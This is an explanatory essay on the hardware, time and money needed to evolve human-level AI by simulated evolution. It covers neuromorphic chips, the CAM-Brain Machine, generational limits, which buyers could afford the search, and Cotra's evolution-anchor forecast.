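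Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate neurons and do most of their work only when a signal arrives. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*). It ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. Conventional chips handle the irregular wiring of a real brain poorly, so the gain would probably be smaller for the regular networks that most AI researchers use. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) mentions a simulation of cortex that ran in real time on SpiNNaker, another neuromorphic machine, and used less energy than conventional supercomputers would.

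The size of the nervous systems that chips can simulate has grown quickly. *FPGAFly* (2026) puts a fly's nervous system of 166,700 neurons on a single field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. But at that density, the 10^25 neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate would take 6 × 10^19 chips, or about seven billion for every person alive.

The analog circuits in the BrainScaleS-2 chip behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do, and they run 1,000 times faster than biology whatever the size of the network. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes virtual bees that must find their way back to the nest. One chip tested 320 generations of 15 insects, each on a 3.3-minute flight, in about half an hour. The flights would take 11 days one after another in real time, so the search ran about 530 times faster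 than that.

The simulated world has to keep up with such fast neurons. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which a conventional processor on the same chip simulated the surroundings and the senses, and turned the neurons' output into movement. This was manageable for a network of 18 neurons in a very simple world. If simulating the world takes a tenth of the computing time, even infinitely fast brains would make the search only ten times faster. In the Kempner Institute's simulations, the world probably took most of the running time, so a chip that accelerated only the brains would have made little difference.

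### The CAM-Brain Machine

In 1993, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He worked at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and planned to evolve the brain in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. His first hardware was the CAM-8, a $40,000 machine from MIT that could update 200 million cells a second.

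It was too slow. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, calculate the work needed to evolve one module, a small network that grows inside a cube of 13,824 cells. A search tested up to 60,000 candidates, and each test could take 1,000 updates of the whole cube:

60,000 candidates × 1,000 updates × 13,824 cells = 8.3 × 10^11 cell updates

This took the CAM-8 up to 69 minutes. An insect-like brain of 10,000 modules would have taken 500 days.

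Korkin's company, Genobyte, built a replacement from 72 FPGAs. The CAM-Brain Machine had a separate circuit for each of the 13,824 cells and updated them all at once, up to 11 million times a second. It recombined and mutated the genomes in hardware, and loaded the next candidate while it tested the current one. The designers had to limit signals between neurons to one bit to fit the cells onto the chips.

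The machine was 570 to 751 times as fast as the CAM-8. Its designers advertised that it could evolve a module in about a second, but the largest search would take 5.5 seconds at top speed. At that rate, evolving 10,000 modules would take 15 hours instead of 500 days. The machine cost about $500,000 and performed around 50 times as many updates per dollar as the CAM-8, though some of that gain came from newer chips. The designers estimated that it matched 1,000 to 10,000 personal computers on this one algorithm, which is 14 to 140 computers per FPGA.

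Evolution was only meant to design the modules. People would specify what each module should do, then connect up to 32,768 of them into a brain of at most 37.7 million neurons. The brain would control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors. De Garis and colleagues called evolving its movements on the robot itself "hopelessly slow" and planned to use a commercial physics program instead. They conceded that this partly defeated the purpose of fast hardware, but expected few modules to control movement.

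The machine did work, and *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (2001) presents some of the first experiments on the actual hardware. According to *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, Genobyte's own machine entered the 2001 Guinness Book of World Records as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain", with 74.5 million artificial neurons. That number measures the machine's size, not its ability. The kitten that Korkin demonstrated was virtual.

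De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought a machine in 2000. Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted de Garis's account of what followed. The machine often cut the power in Starlab's first building, and de Garis saw it running for only about a month. By his account, the supplier switched it off over the internet because Starlab had not paid in full, and Starlab then went bankrupt. He thought the machines in Japan and Europe were "probably gathering dust".

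The project therefore ended before anyone could find out whether an assembly of evolved modules would produce interesting behaviour. De Garis added that even a successful machine would have needed replacing every five years because ordinary chips were improving so quickly.

### Does special hardware add only a few orders of magnitude?

Shulman and Bostrom claim that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could contribute "only a few more orders of magnitude". They don't give a calculation, but real neurons are a useful comparison because they are very efficient hardware for what neurons do. The table uses the earlier comparison of simulated and real neurons to show how much energy engineers could save with a chip as efficient as a neuron.

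| Neuron model | Power compared with a real neuron | Possible saving (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 times | 0.7 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 6,000 times | 3.8 |
| Multicompartment | 5 to 50 million times | 6.7 to 7.7 |

The claim holds for the first two models. Special hardware could save more than "a few" orders of magnitude for the most detailed neurons, but those estimates start at 3 × 10^50 FLOP, so the remaining computation would still be enormous. Chips that imitate neurons this closely might also prevent evolution from changing the neurons' design. If intelligence depended on a feature that the designers had not wired in, the search could never find it.

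Even all three kinds of improvement together wouldn't make a one-year rerun feasible at the evolution anchor. The rerun would need about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, and a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre peaks at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A thousand such centres, with chips a thousand times as fast for the same power, could do ten million times as much computation in ten years as one Rubin centre could in a year. That would still be too little by a factor of about 200,000. Shulman and Bostrom are right that hardware alone can't make up the difference, so the search itself would have to need far less computation.

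### Generations have to wait for one another

More machines can test more candidates at once, but nobody can test a child before its parents have been selected. However many machines there are:

shortest running time = number of generations × duration of one test

Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, measured this effect on the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with 850,000 small processors. Each processor kept 32 agents and exchanged some of them with its neighbours. The test was trivial, because each agent's fitness was a number stored in its genome. The population went through 17,734 generations a second with 1,600 processors and 17,688 with 562,500. Using about 350 times as many processors increased the population by the same factor without making the generations any faster.

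The total number of births is therefore a poor guide to how far a population can evolve. Moreno and his co-authors compare Avida, a program in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve, with a flask of *E. coli* bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment. Both produce roughly 200 million births a day. Avida's population of 10,000 goes through 20,000 generations a day, while the bacteria, with an effective population of 30 million, go through six.

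The table shows how the duration of a test limits the search.

| Test | Time per generation | A million generations | A billion generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one number, Wafer-Scale Engine | 0.00006 seconds | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| 3.3-minute flights of 15 insects, one BrainScaleS-2 chip | 5.6 seconds | 65 days | 180 years |
| One day, real robots | 1 day | 2,700 years | 2.7 million years |
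| Thirty-year life, at 1,000 times real speed | 11 days | 30,000 years | 30 million years |

This limit makes it doubtful that any simulation could run a billion times faster than life, as Shulman and Bostrom's one-year rerun requires. If the program updates each neuron once per simulated millisecond, it must update each neuron 10^12 times per real second, one update after another. That leaves a picosecond for each update, in which light travels 0.3 millimetres. Today's processors run at a few billion cycles a second. Even with one update per cycle at a billion cycles a second, simulating a billion years of evolution would take a thousand years. More FLOP/s would not help unless the engineers also shortened the history, for instance by using shorter tests or fewer generations.

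A larger population can reduce the number of generations somewhat, because rare useful mutations turn up sooner and selection can be harsher. But harsher selection requires much more computation, as in the earlier example of keeping one candidate in 1,024. Good designs also take time to spread. On a square of 750 by 750 processors that exchange agents only with their neighbours, a useful mutation needs about 1,500 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one.

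### Robots in the real world

A physical robot doesn't need a simulated world, because real gravity, friction and light already act on it in perfect detail. Winfield, who has long written robot simulators, warns that robots that work well in simulation often don't in reality, and that this "reality gap" is especially troublesome for evolved robots. A more accurate simulator would narrow the gap, but in his experience each additional 1 percent of accuracy takes far more than 1 percent extra computing and programming.

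This realism makes evolution slower. If each test lasts a day, a population of a thousand robots could carry out 365,000 tests a year, but it would complete only 365 generations, no more than a smaller population would. Even short tests add up. The bee experiment that took BrainScaleS-2 half an hour would take fifteen flying robots almost 18 hours in the air, plus time to recharge.

Shulman and Bostrom judge that robots acting in real time might take millions of years to repeat important evolutionary developments. They call the cost and speed penalties prohibitive, and add that it would be hard to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild. Their estimate is reasonable if robot generations last as long as natural ones, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago. If those ancestors' generations lasted 20 years, there have been 300,000 since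 then, and robots tested for one day per generation could complete as many in about 820 years. That is still far too long for any project, even though it assumes starting with a robot as capable as an ape.

Robots also save the least computation where they are most practical. The saving would be largest for animals with tiny brains, but nobody can build 10^21 robotic worms that feed and reproduce in soil. Engineers can build robots large enough to carry or communicate with a human-sized brain, but the saving may then be small because each robot's brain would still need about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of an H100.

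Evolving the bodies would be slower still, because engineers can copy a new brain onto a robot in seconds but have to manufacture each new body. Robots are more useful as a check on a virtual run. Researchers could do most of the search in simulation, test a few of the best candidates on real machines, and correct the simulator where its results differ from the real ones.

### Who can pay for a special chip

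The buyer of a custom chip pays a large fixed cost for its design before the first test. Suppose the design costs $100 million and the finished chip does the same work for a hundredth of the price of rented processors. The custom chip saves money only if the rented processors would have cost more than about $101 million. If ordinary AI chips continue to become 40 percent more efficient each year, three years of design work would also reduce the custom chip's advantage by a factor of 2.7.

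A company that already designs AI chips is in the best position to take this risk, especially if it can sell the result to other customers. A university would do better to use FPGAs, which don't require manufacturing a new chip, or to rent hardware that someone else has developed for a larger market. Moreno and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, took the second approach, developing their software on Cerebras's free emulator and running it on a wafer-scale machine at a supercomputing centre. Cerebras had designed the chip for training neural networks, so the researchers had to fit their agents into the 48 kilobytes of memory beside each processor.

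## Who could afford it today?

Custom chips favour buyers who can already afford an enormous amount of computing. Only a few academic institutions or large corporations could evolve a human-level AI if the cost were within a large institution's budget but beyond everybody else's. Governments would then find such projects fairly easy to supervise, because there would be few of them and they would need conspicuous amounts of hardware. But estimates of the computation differ by tens of orders of magnitude, so the cost could fall outside that range.

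Published opinions differ on whether anyone could afford this today. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) concludes that the computation needed greatly exceeds what exists or will exist in the near future, and that on some assumptions nobody may ever have enough. Clune thinks small teams can already start work on algorithms that might produce general AI. He thinks building AI by hand, by contrast, could end in something like the Apollo program, with a very large team working for years or decades. These views are compatible, because a small team can afford to start a search even if it could never pay for the whole thing.

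The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) surveyed 72 active projects aiming at general AI. Private corporations ran about half of them, and academic institutions came second. There were more corporate projects and fewer academic ones than in 2017. The survey wasn't limited to projects using evolution, and it doesn't show that price kept anyone else out, since researchers may work in companies and universities simply because those places employ them.

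### What a dollar buys

An H100 graphics processor performs at most about 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose that renting one costs $2 an hour and that the program keeps it half busy:

10^15 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 0.5 ÷ $2 ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

A reasonable round figure for 2026 is therefore 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A rent of $4 would halve that figure, and a simulation that needed high-precision arithmetic might get only a tenth or a twentieth as many FLOP per dollar.

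The price of electricity limits how much cheaper computing on the same hardware could get. At 10^12 FLOP per joule and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar's worth of electricity powers 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Even if the chips were free, the electricity would cost about a thirty-sixth of the rental price.

In 2014, Christiano considered the same question in KatjaGrace's reading group and estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or 10^20 FLOPS-years. That is 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^15 per dollar. A dollar now buys roughly 160 times as much, partly because AI chips use less precise arithmetic. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* quotes a figure of about 10^20 operations per second for all the world's computers. A year of computing at that rate would now cost about $3 billion.

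At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the computation for training GPT-3 would cost about $300,000. Simulating a human-sized brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would cost about $4 for an hour, $100 for a day and $1 million for a thirty-year life. The evolution anchor would cost:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^18 FLOP per dollar = $10^23

The whole world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so it would need nearly a billion years to pay.

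### What each buyer could buy

The budgets in the table are round figures chosen for the calculation. The national computer has 10,000 processors like the H100, running for a year at half their peak speed. The trillion dollars for the four largest technology companies is somewhat more than they plan to invest in 2026, and the coalition of states contributes a little under a tenth of annual world output. The fourth column shows how many orders of magnitude engineers would have to cut from the evolution anchor.

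| Buyer | Budget | FLOP | Savings needed | One-day tests of a human-sized brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,000 | 10^21 | 20 | 10 |
| University group | $10 million | 10^25 | 16 | 100,000 |
| National research computer, one year | $200 million | 2 × 10^26 | 14.7 | 2 million |
| One leading AI company | $50 billion | 5 × 10^28 | 12.3 | 500 million |
| Four largest technology companies | $1 trillion | 10^30 | 11 | 10 billion |
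| Coalition of states | $10 trillion | 10^31 | 10 | 100 billion |

The large budgets overstate how much computing could go to the search. A trillion dollars at $2 an hour would rent 57 million H100s for a year, but nobody has that many to rent, and trying to rent them would drive up the price. The companies also spend much of the money on buildings and on computers that serve their customers. If they gave a tenth of their budgets to an evolutionary search, they would need savings of 12 orders of magnitude instead of 11.

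According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra guessed that people would be willing to spend $1 billion in 2025, rising eventually to 1 percent of the United States' GDP, or about $200 billion at the time. Fitting those budgets would require savings of 14 and 11.7 orders of magnitude, respectively.

With savings of less than 10 orders of magnitude, even the coalition couldn't afford the search. At around 12, a single leading company or a large state could pay for it, but no university could. Between 14 and 16, the price falls from $1 billion to $10 million, and a few rich universities could also afford it. Past 16, thousands of firms, foundations and wealthy people could pay for it.

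Taken literally, the claim that only a few academic institutions or large corporations could afford the search is true only if the savings are about 14 to 16 orders of magnitude. A looser version, that the largest companies could afford it together but an ordinary person could not, is true if the savings are 11 to 20 orders of magnitude.

Evolutionary search in general, by contrast, is already cheap. Twelve hours on one H100 would cost $24, and that is enough for a run of the Kempner Institute's largest world with sighted agents. The institute's 40 runs with and without a compass would cost at most about $260 in total. The largest EGGROLL run, on 128 processors for up to 24 hours, would cost about $6,000. Universities do this research because they have the skills and the interest, and a determined hobbyist could pay for much of it.

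### The least a search could cost

Savings of 20 orders of magnitude would leave an individual with 10^21 FLOP for the entire search. That would run one human-sized brain for less than 12 days. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain, it would last about three years, still too short to raise a single candidate to adulthood.

Much shorter tests would help. Christiano thought it wouldn't be surprising if someone could assess a human's fitness as well as nature does in about an hour, using a carefully designed environment and cutting short most of the brain's development. An individual's $1,000 would then buy about 280 tests, but Winfield's typical search for a robot controller with 100 neurons uses 100,000. It is hard to believe that a search for a human-level mind could need so few tests unless engineers had already designed nearly all of the mind.

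The university group is in a better position. It could afford 100,000 one-day tests, the same number as in Winfield's toy search, or nearly 3 million one-hour tests. That seems very few for such an ambitious search, though not absurdly few if the candidates start out capable and each generation improves them.

The earlier example of a genome with 25 megabytes of useful information gives an idea of a more demanding search. It needed 1,000 candidates in each of 2 × 10^8 generations:

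| Length of each test | Total cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years | $2 × 10^17 | Nobody |
| One day | $20 trillion | Twice the coalition's budget |
| One hour | $700 billion | The four companies together |

Even the cheapest version would take 23,000 years with brains running at natural speed, or 23 years with brains running a thousand times faster, no matter how many machines the buyer had.

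These examples make the cheap end of the range less likely, but they don't establish a firm minimum, because nobody knows how many tests are necessary or whether human-level intelligence needs a human-sized brain. A search with a million one-day tests would cost $100 million, which is already too much for the university group.

### How the band compares with the published estimates

The savings needed depend on the starting estimate. The table repeats the calculation for larger totals, including one quoted in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* that counts copying genes and building proteins as computing operations.

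| Estimate | Total FLOP | Price | Savings for the four companies | Savings for a university group | Savings for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | $10^23 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | $3 × 10^26 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 23.5 |
| Genes and proteins included | 10^50 | $10^32 | 20 | 25 | 29 |
| Most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | $3 × 10^33 | 21.5 | 26.5 | 30.5 |

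Shulman and Bostrom's lowest figure for the savings, 5 orders of magnitude, would reduce the price of the evolution anchor to $10^18, or about 10,000 years of world output. Saving 10 orders of magnitude would reduce it to $10 trillion, just within the coalition's budget, and saving 25 would reduce it to one cent. None of these figures is between 11 and 16 orders of magnitude, the range in which the largest companies could pay but a university group couldn't. With the most detailed neuron model, saving 25 orders of magnitude would bring the price to $300 million, which the largest companies could pay but a university group couldn't.

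Those three figures were examples, not a forecast, but they show how easily the price can fall outside the band. Suppose, for illustration, that every saving from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude is equally likely. Starting from the anchor, there is a 30 percent chance that even the four companies can't afford the search, a 25 percent chance that they can but a university group can't, and a 45 percent chance that a university group can. Most of that 45 percent is hard to believe, because it would require finding a human-level mind with less computation than ten human lifetimes. If we count only the part where the search can run a reasonable number of tests, the main possibilities are that nobody can afford it or that only the largest institutions can.

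Cotra was far less optimistic about savings. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she assumed that better algorithms could eventually cut the evolution anchor from its 2020 level by at most a factor of 100,000. Even then, nobody could afford the remaining computation at today's prices.

Christiano suggested much larger savings. He thought methods like gradient descent might save 10 orders of magnitude, one-hour tests about 5, and better mutations and record-keeping a few more. If "a few" means three, the total is 18, and the anchor's price falls to $100,000. He gave more than a 1 percent chance that the project would already have been tractable in 2014 with a clean theoretical understanding of evolution and enough motivation.

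However, these savings don't all apply to the anchor, because its computation took place mostly in worms. Christiano says that the advantage of gradient descent could be as large as the number of parameters being trained. A nematode has about 5,000 synapses, so at one parameter per synapse, gradient descent saves at most 3.7 orders of magnitude. Cutting each nematode's test from a month to an hour saves another 2.9, and better mutations save three, as before. The total is 9.6 orders of magnitude, which leaves a price of about $25 trillion. Saving the full 18 would be possible only in a search that used large brains, which would have a different starting cost. Subtracting the largest plausible saving of each kind from 10^41 can therefore make evolution look far too cheap.

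Winfield's estimate is easier to convert into money because it covers brains of human complexity. In Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), he put the energy needed at about 200 years of world energy use. That much energy would cost $10^17 and could power 10^35 FLOP on current hardware. Correcting for tests he seems to have counted twice lowers the cost to between $1 trillion and $90 trillion. The lower end matches the four companies' budget, but it depends on his assumption that a million tests would be enough.

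Correcting for the luck of evolution on Earth could raise the price by two to ten orders of magnitude, and richly simulated worlds might raise it further. *Computation complexity of AGI design* treats the discovery of a general intelligence as a computationally intractable problem that evolution solved only by luck, and concludes that people would have to reverse-engineer the human brain. If that is right, no buyer in the table has a large enough budget, and the money would be better spent on neuroscience.

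### Staff, worlds and failed runs

A search that needs $10 million of computing may cost much more in total because it also needs researchers. If employing a researcher costs $300,000 a year, thirty people working for five years cost $45 million. A large company could easily afford that, but it is several times the university group's whole budget. Once the computation has been cut by about 16 orders of magnitude, cutting it further would reduce the thirty-person team's total cost by less than a fifth. A team of three would cost $4.5 million over the same period, so Clune's small teams could still compete if three people were enough.

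Who could afford it depends largely on whether people or programs build the training environments. Clune says that creating every environment by hand, and finding the right order, would be extremely difficult, slow and expensive. For example, if the agents needed 10,000 environments and each took one person a month, the work would cost $250 million. He proposes letting a program invent the environments, which would replace that labor with more computation. Small teams might start sooner this way, but they would need more computing to finish.

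Free software reduces the cost for everyone, because even a small team can start from other people's work. About half of the projects in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's survey published open-source code. *JaxLife* (2024) presents an evolution simulator that can run on several AI chips at once. Its agents evolve by natural selection and can program robots, which in principle could carry out any computation. Its designers added the robots because they thought agents in earlier simulators could never build advanced machines or communicate about mathematics. Nobody knows whether any existing simulated world is rich enough to produce human-level intelligence.

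A failed run is much worse for a small buyer than for a large one. If one run in ten succeeds, a company that can afford 22 runs has a 90 percent chance of at least one success, while a university that can afford only one has a 10 percent chance. For the university to match the company's chances, the cost of a run would have to fall by 17.3 orders of magnitude instead of 16. More runs don't help if they all fail for the same reason, such as a simulated world that doesn't select for intelligence.

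One participant in the reading group warned that people are bad at estimating the cost of large software projects. Another answered that this probably adds only a factor of two or so, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. A factor of two matters little when the question is whether the project would cost $10 million or $10 trillion, but it may force a university with a fixed grant to abandon the project.

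Buyers also have to want the result enough to risk the money. Christiano took $500 billion as a conservative value for a successful program. At that value, a 1 percent chance of success justifies spending $5 billion, and at that budget the search would need savings of 13.3 orders of magnitude. A commenter fairly objected that nobody could put a meaningful cash value on such a program, since even the range of possible outcomes was unknown. A company would also compare the search with ordinary AI training, which produces something it can sell much sooner.

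Universities would have trouble supporting an evolutionary run that lasts for years without a publishable result. Clune points out that science usually rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year, and that even AI companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tended to divide their staff into small teams with separate projects. He was describing an obstacle to assembling an AI by hand, but a long evolutionary run would face it too.

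### Would shared computers let more people in?

A national research computer can give a university access to hardware it could never buy. In the example above, a full year of the machine's time is worth $200 million, and a search would need savings of 14.7 orders of magnitude to fit within it. But many projects share such a machine. A project that received 1 percent of the time would have 2 × 10^24 FLOP, worth $2 million, which is less than the university group's own budget. That share would let researchers with no money run a small search. A larger one would be possible only if the government gave one project most of the machine, in effect choosing who could attempt it.

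Volunteers could also lend their home computers. Suppose a million people each contribute 10^13 FLOP/s for eight hours a day, or about 10^7 seconds a year:

10^6 computers × 10^13 FLOP/s × 10^7 seconds = 10^26 FLOP a year

This is worth $100 million and would require savings of 15 orders of magnitude. Running every test on two computers to catch errors and cheating would halve the useful total.

Evolution seems easy to divide among volunteers' home computers, because a central computer could send out genomes and collect only the scores, but home computers have far too little memory to simulate a human-sized brain. Such a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. Even with enough memory, a computer running at 10^13 FLOP/s would need 100 seconds to simulate one second of the brain's activity. A one-day test would take 300 days if the computer ran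 for eight hours a day.

Volunteers could run the early stages of a search, because small brains need little memory. The fruit fly's 50 million synapses take up only about 50 megabytes. The volunteers would have to use many separate worlds, since home internet connections are too slow to keep one large world synchronized. The Kempner experiments are evidence against that arrangement, because a few large worlds did better in them than many small ones.

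## What does the price tell us about when human-level AI will arrive?

Nobody can afford 10^41 FLOP today, but computing gets cheaper every year. If that much computation is enough to produce human-level AI, the year somebody can buy that much computation is a late estimate of when it will arrive, because a cheaper method may succeed first. Cotra used this reasoning in one of the most influential forecasts of AI.

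### The evolution anchor among six estimates

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra made six estimates from biology and weighted each by her probability that it describes the least computation that would be enough.

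| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network as demanding to run, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
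| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain-sized network, with feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The more experience this takes, the more each training example costs.

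The 10 percent weight is Cotra's probability that training would need roughly as much computation as evolution used, rather than much less. But her probability that evolution's total would be enough is about 90 percent, because that includes every case in which a smaller amount would work. She thought 75 percent was also defensible, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50 percent or less.

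One of her reasons came from AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her estimate is less than evolution computed in a second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. She also pointed out that food and space determined the size of animal populations, which were probably much larger than an efficient search would need.

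Ahuja and Schmidt call the evolution anchor a soft upper bound. Cotra's distribution has its median at evolution's total computation and a long tail towards smaller amounts. She saw fairly simple ways to improve on evolution, but didn't lower the median for them, partly to make up for things she had left out, such as the forerunners of neurons. She gave a 10 percent chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case nobody would build transformative AI this century.

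### When could somebody afford it?

Cotra combined the six estimates with three trends, which *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises. For the evolution anchor, her assumptions were:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two years, but can reduce it by at most a factor of 100,000, to 10^36 FLOP.
- A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. This doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 10^24.
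- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Budgets double every two years until they reach 1 percent of the GDP of the United States, then about $200 billion, which grows by 3 percent a year.

The limit on algorithmic savings was higher for this anchor than for those that require less compute, such as the lifetime anchor, where it was a factor of 100. The table combines the three trends, treating the $200 billion as a figure for 2025.

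| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2050 | 3 × 10^36 | 4 × 10^20 | $420 billion | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2080 | 10^36 | 10^24 | $1 trillion | 10^36 |
| 2100 | 10^36 | 10^24 | $1.8 trillion | 2 × 10^36 |

The anchor's median therefore becomes affordable around 2080. The buyer would get only 10^36 FLOP, but algorithms would have improved enough for that to achieve what 10^41 FLOP would have achieved in 2020. Without those algorithmic savings, the budget would have to keep growing by 3 percent a year for another 390 years to buy the full 10^41 FLOP.

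Cotra's full model used probability distributions instead of single figures. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, this anchor alone reached a 50 percent chance of transformative AI only around 2090, and the chance was still about 50 percent in 2100. The chance levels off because algorithms and hardware have both reached their assumed limits by then, and economic growth of 3 percent a year takes 78 years to multiply a budget by ten. The date is therefore very sensitive to those limits. If hardware stopped improving at 4 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar instead of 10^24, the simple calculation would give 2110 instead of 2080.

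### A century of Moore's law, with newer prices

Moore's law is the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors, and people often use the name for the falling price of computing in general. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of Moore's law would not be enough to rerun evolution. At the rate of growth they assumed, a computer that could perform 10^41 FLOP in one year would arrive around 2129.

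Cotra's date is about fifty years earlier because she didn't rely on hardware alone. AlphaStar's training cost roughly $1 million, so the gap in 2020 was 18 orders of magnitude. In her forecast, by 2080 cheaper hardware closes seven of them, larger budgets close six, and better algorithms close five.

Newer figures change both results. A dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP in 2026, roughly twice what Cotra's assumptions imply for that year, and recent hardware has delivered about 40 percent more computation per dollar each year, compared with her 32 percent. She was much further off on algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that they have become about three times as efficient each year. He says this error made her whole forecast inaccurate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*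 quotes three similar estimates, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates a factor of about four a year, with substantial uncertainty.

Faster algorithmic progress does not bring the evolution anchor's date forward. If algorithms improved by a factor of three a year, they would reach the anchor's 100,000-fold limit by about 2031 instead of 2053, but the buyer would still have to wait for cheaper hardware. A budget of $1 trillion buys 10^36 FLOP only once each dollar buys 10^24. If hardware provides 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2026 and improves by 40 percent a year, it will take 41 years to reach that level, until 2067.

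The size of the allowance matters far more. If algorithms could save ten orders of magnitude instead of five, the same calculation would give a date of about 2041. But nobody has measured how much they could save in an evolutionary search, and the recent gains come from language models trained by gradient descent.

Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion also needs a small correction. After a century of growth at their rate, a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre would reach about 10^36 FLOP/s. That is more than the evolution anchor needs and more than 10^34, the corrected bottom of their range, but less than the 10^37 needed for their simple neurons. Part of the improvement since 2012 comes from using less precise arithmetic and larger machines, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

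All these dates assume that hardware keeps improving for decades, and physics makes that doubtful. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, getting 10^24 FLOP from a dollar's worth of electricity requires about 3 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. That is about a hundred times the estimated limit of present chip technology, so even 2067 depends on much cheaper electricity or a new kind of computer. Budgets may slow progress much sooner. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that, from some point between 2027 and 2029, the computation used for training will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now.

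### Do biological quantities constrain engineers?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. According to Alexander's summary of his argument, which *Moore's Law* reproduces, scientists working in a laboratory and worms eating other worms design things in such different ways that the computation used by one is no guide to the other. The summary compares this to predicting the properties of a telescope from those of an eye, which nobody would do. The two form images in the same way but differ by many orders of magnitude in every respect that matters.

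This is a strong argument against using 10^41 FLOP as a best guess. It is a weaker argument against using that figure as an upper bound, which requires only that engineers do no worse than evolution. Telescopes support the bound, since people can see much further with them than with the naked eye. But evolution made some things that engineers still can't make, so the telescope comparison can't establish the bound by itself.

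Yudkowsky also argued that progress in AI depends on new kinds of algorithm, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, he thought that relying on scaled-up versions of 2020's algorithms was like expecting ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to match GPT-3 given enough computing power. He expected new ideas to bring human-level AI much sooner than Cotra predicted, and he suggested discarding the biological anchors.

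Carl Shulman replied that progress in software has mostly followed progress in computing power. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of researchers by only a few. He thinks researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after it becomes available. Epoch AI offers some support for this view, noting that many successful deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them.

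Later work makes progress in algorithms hard to separate from growth in computing power. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that improvements cut the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-3 by a factor of 170, but adds that researchers need computing power to discover such improvements. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar idea to forecast that, if OpenAI's computing power grows as the company projects, AI would become able to do month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability about seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

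Shulman's reply makes it reasonable to forecast AI from computing power. It gives no reason to think that 10^41 FLOP is the relevant amount, so it answers Yudkowsky's second argument better than his first.

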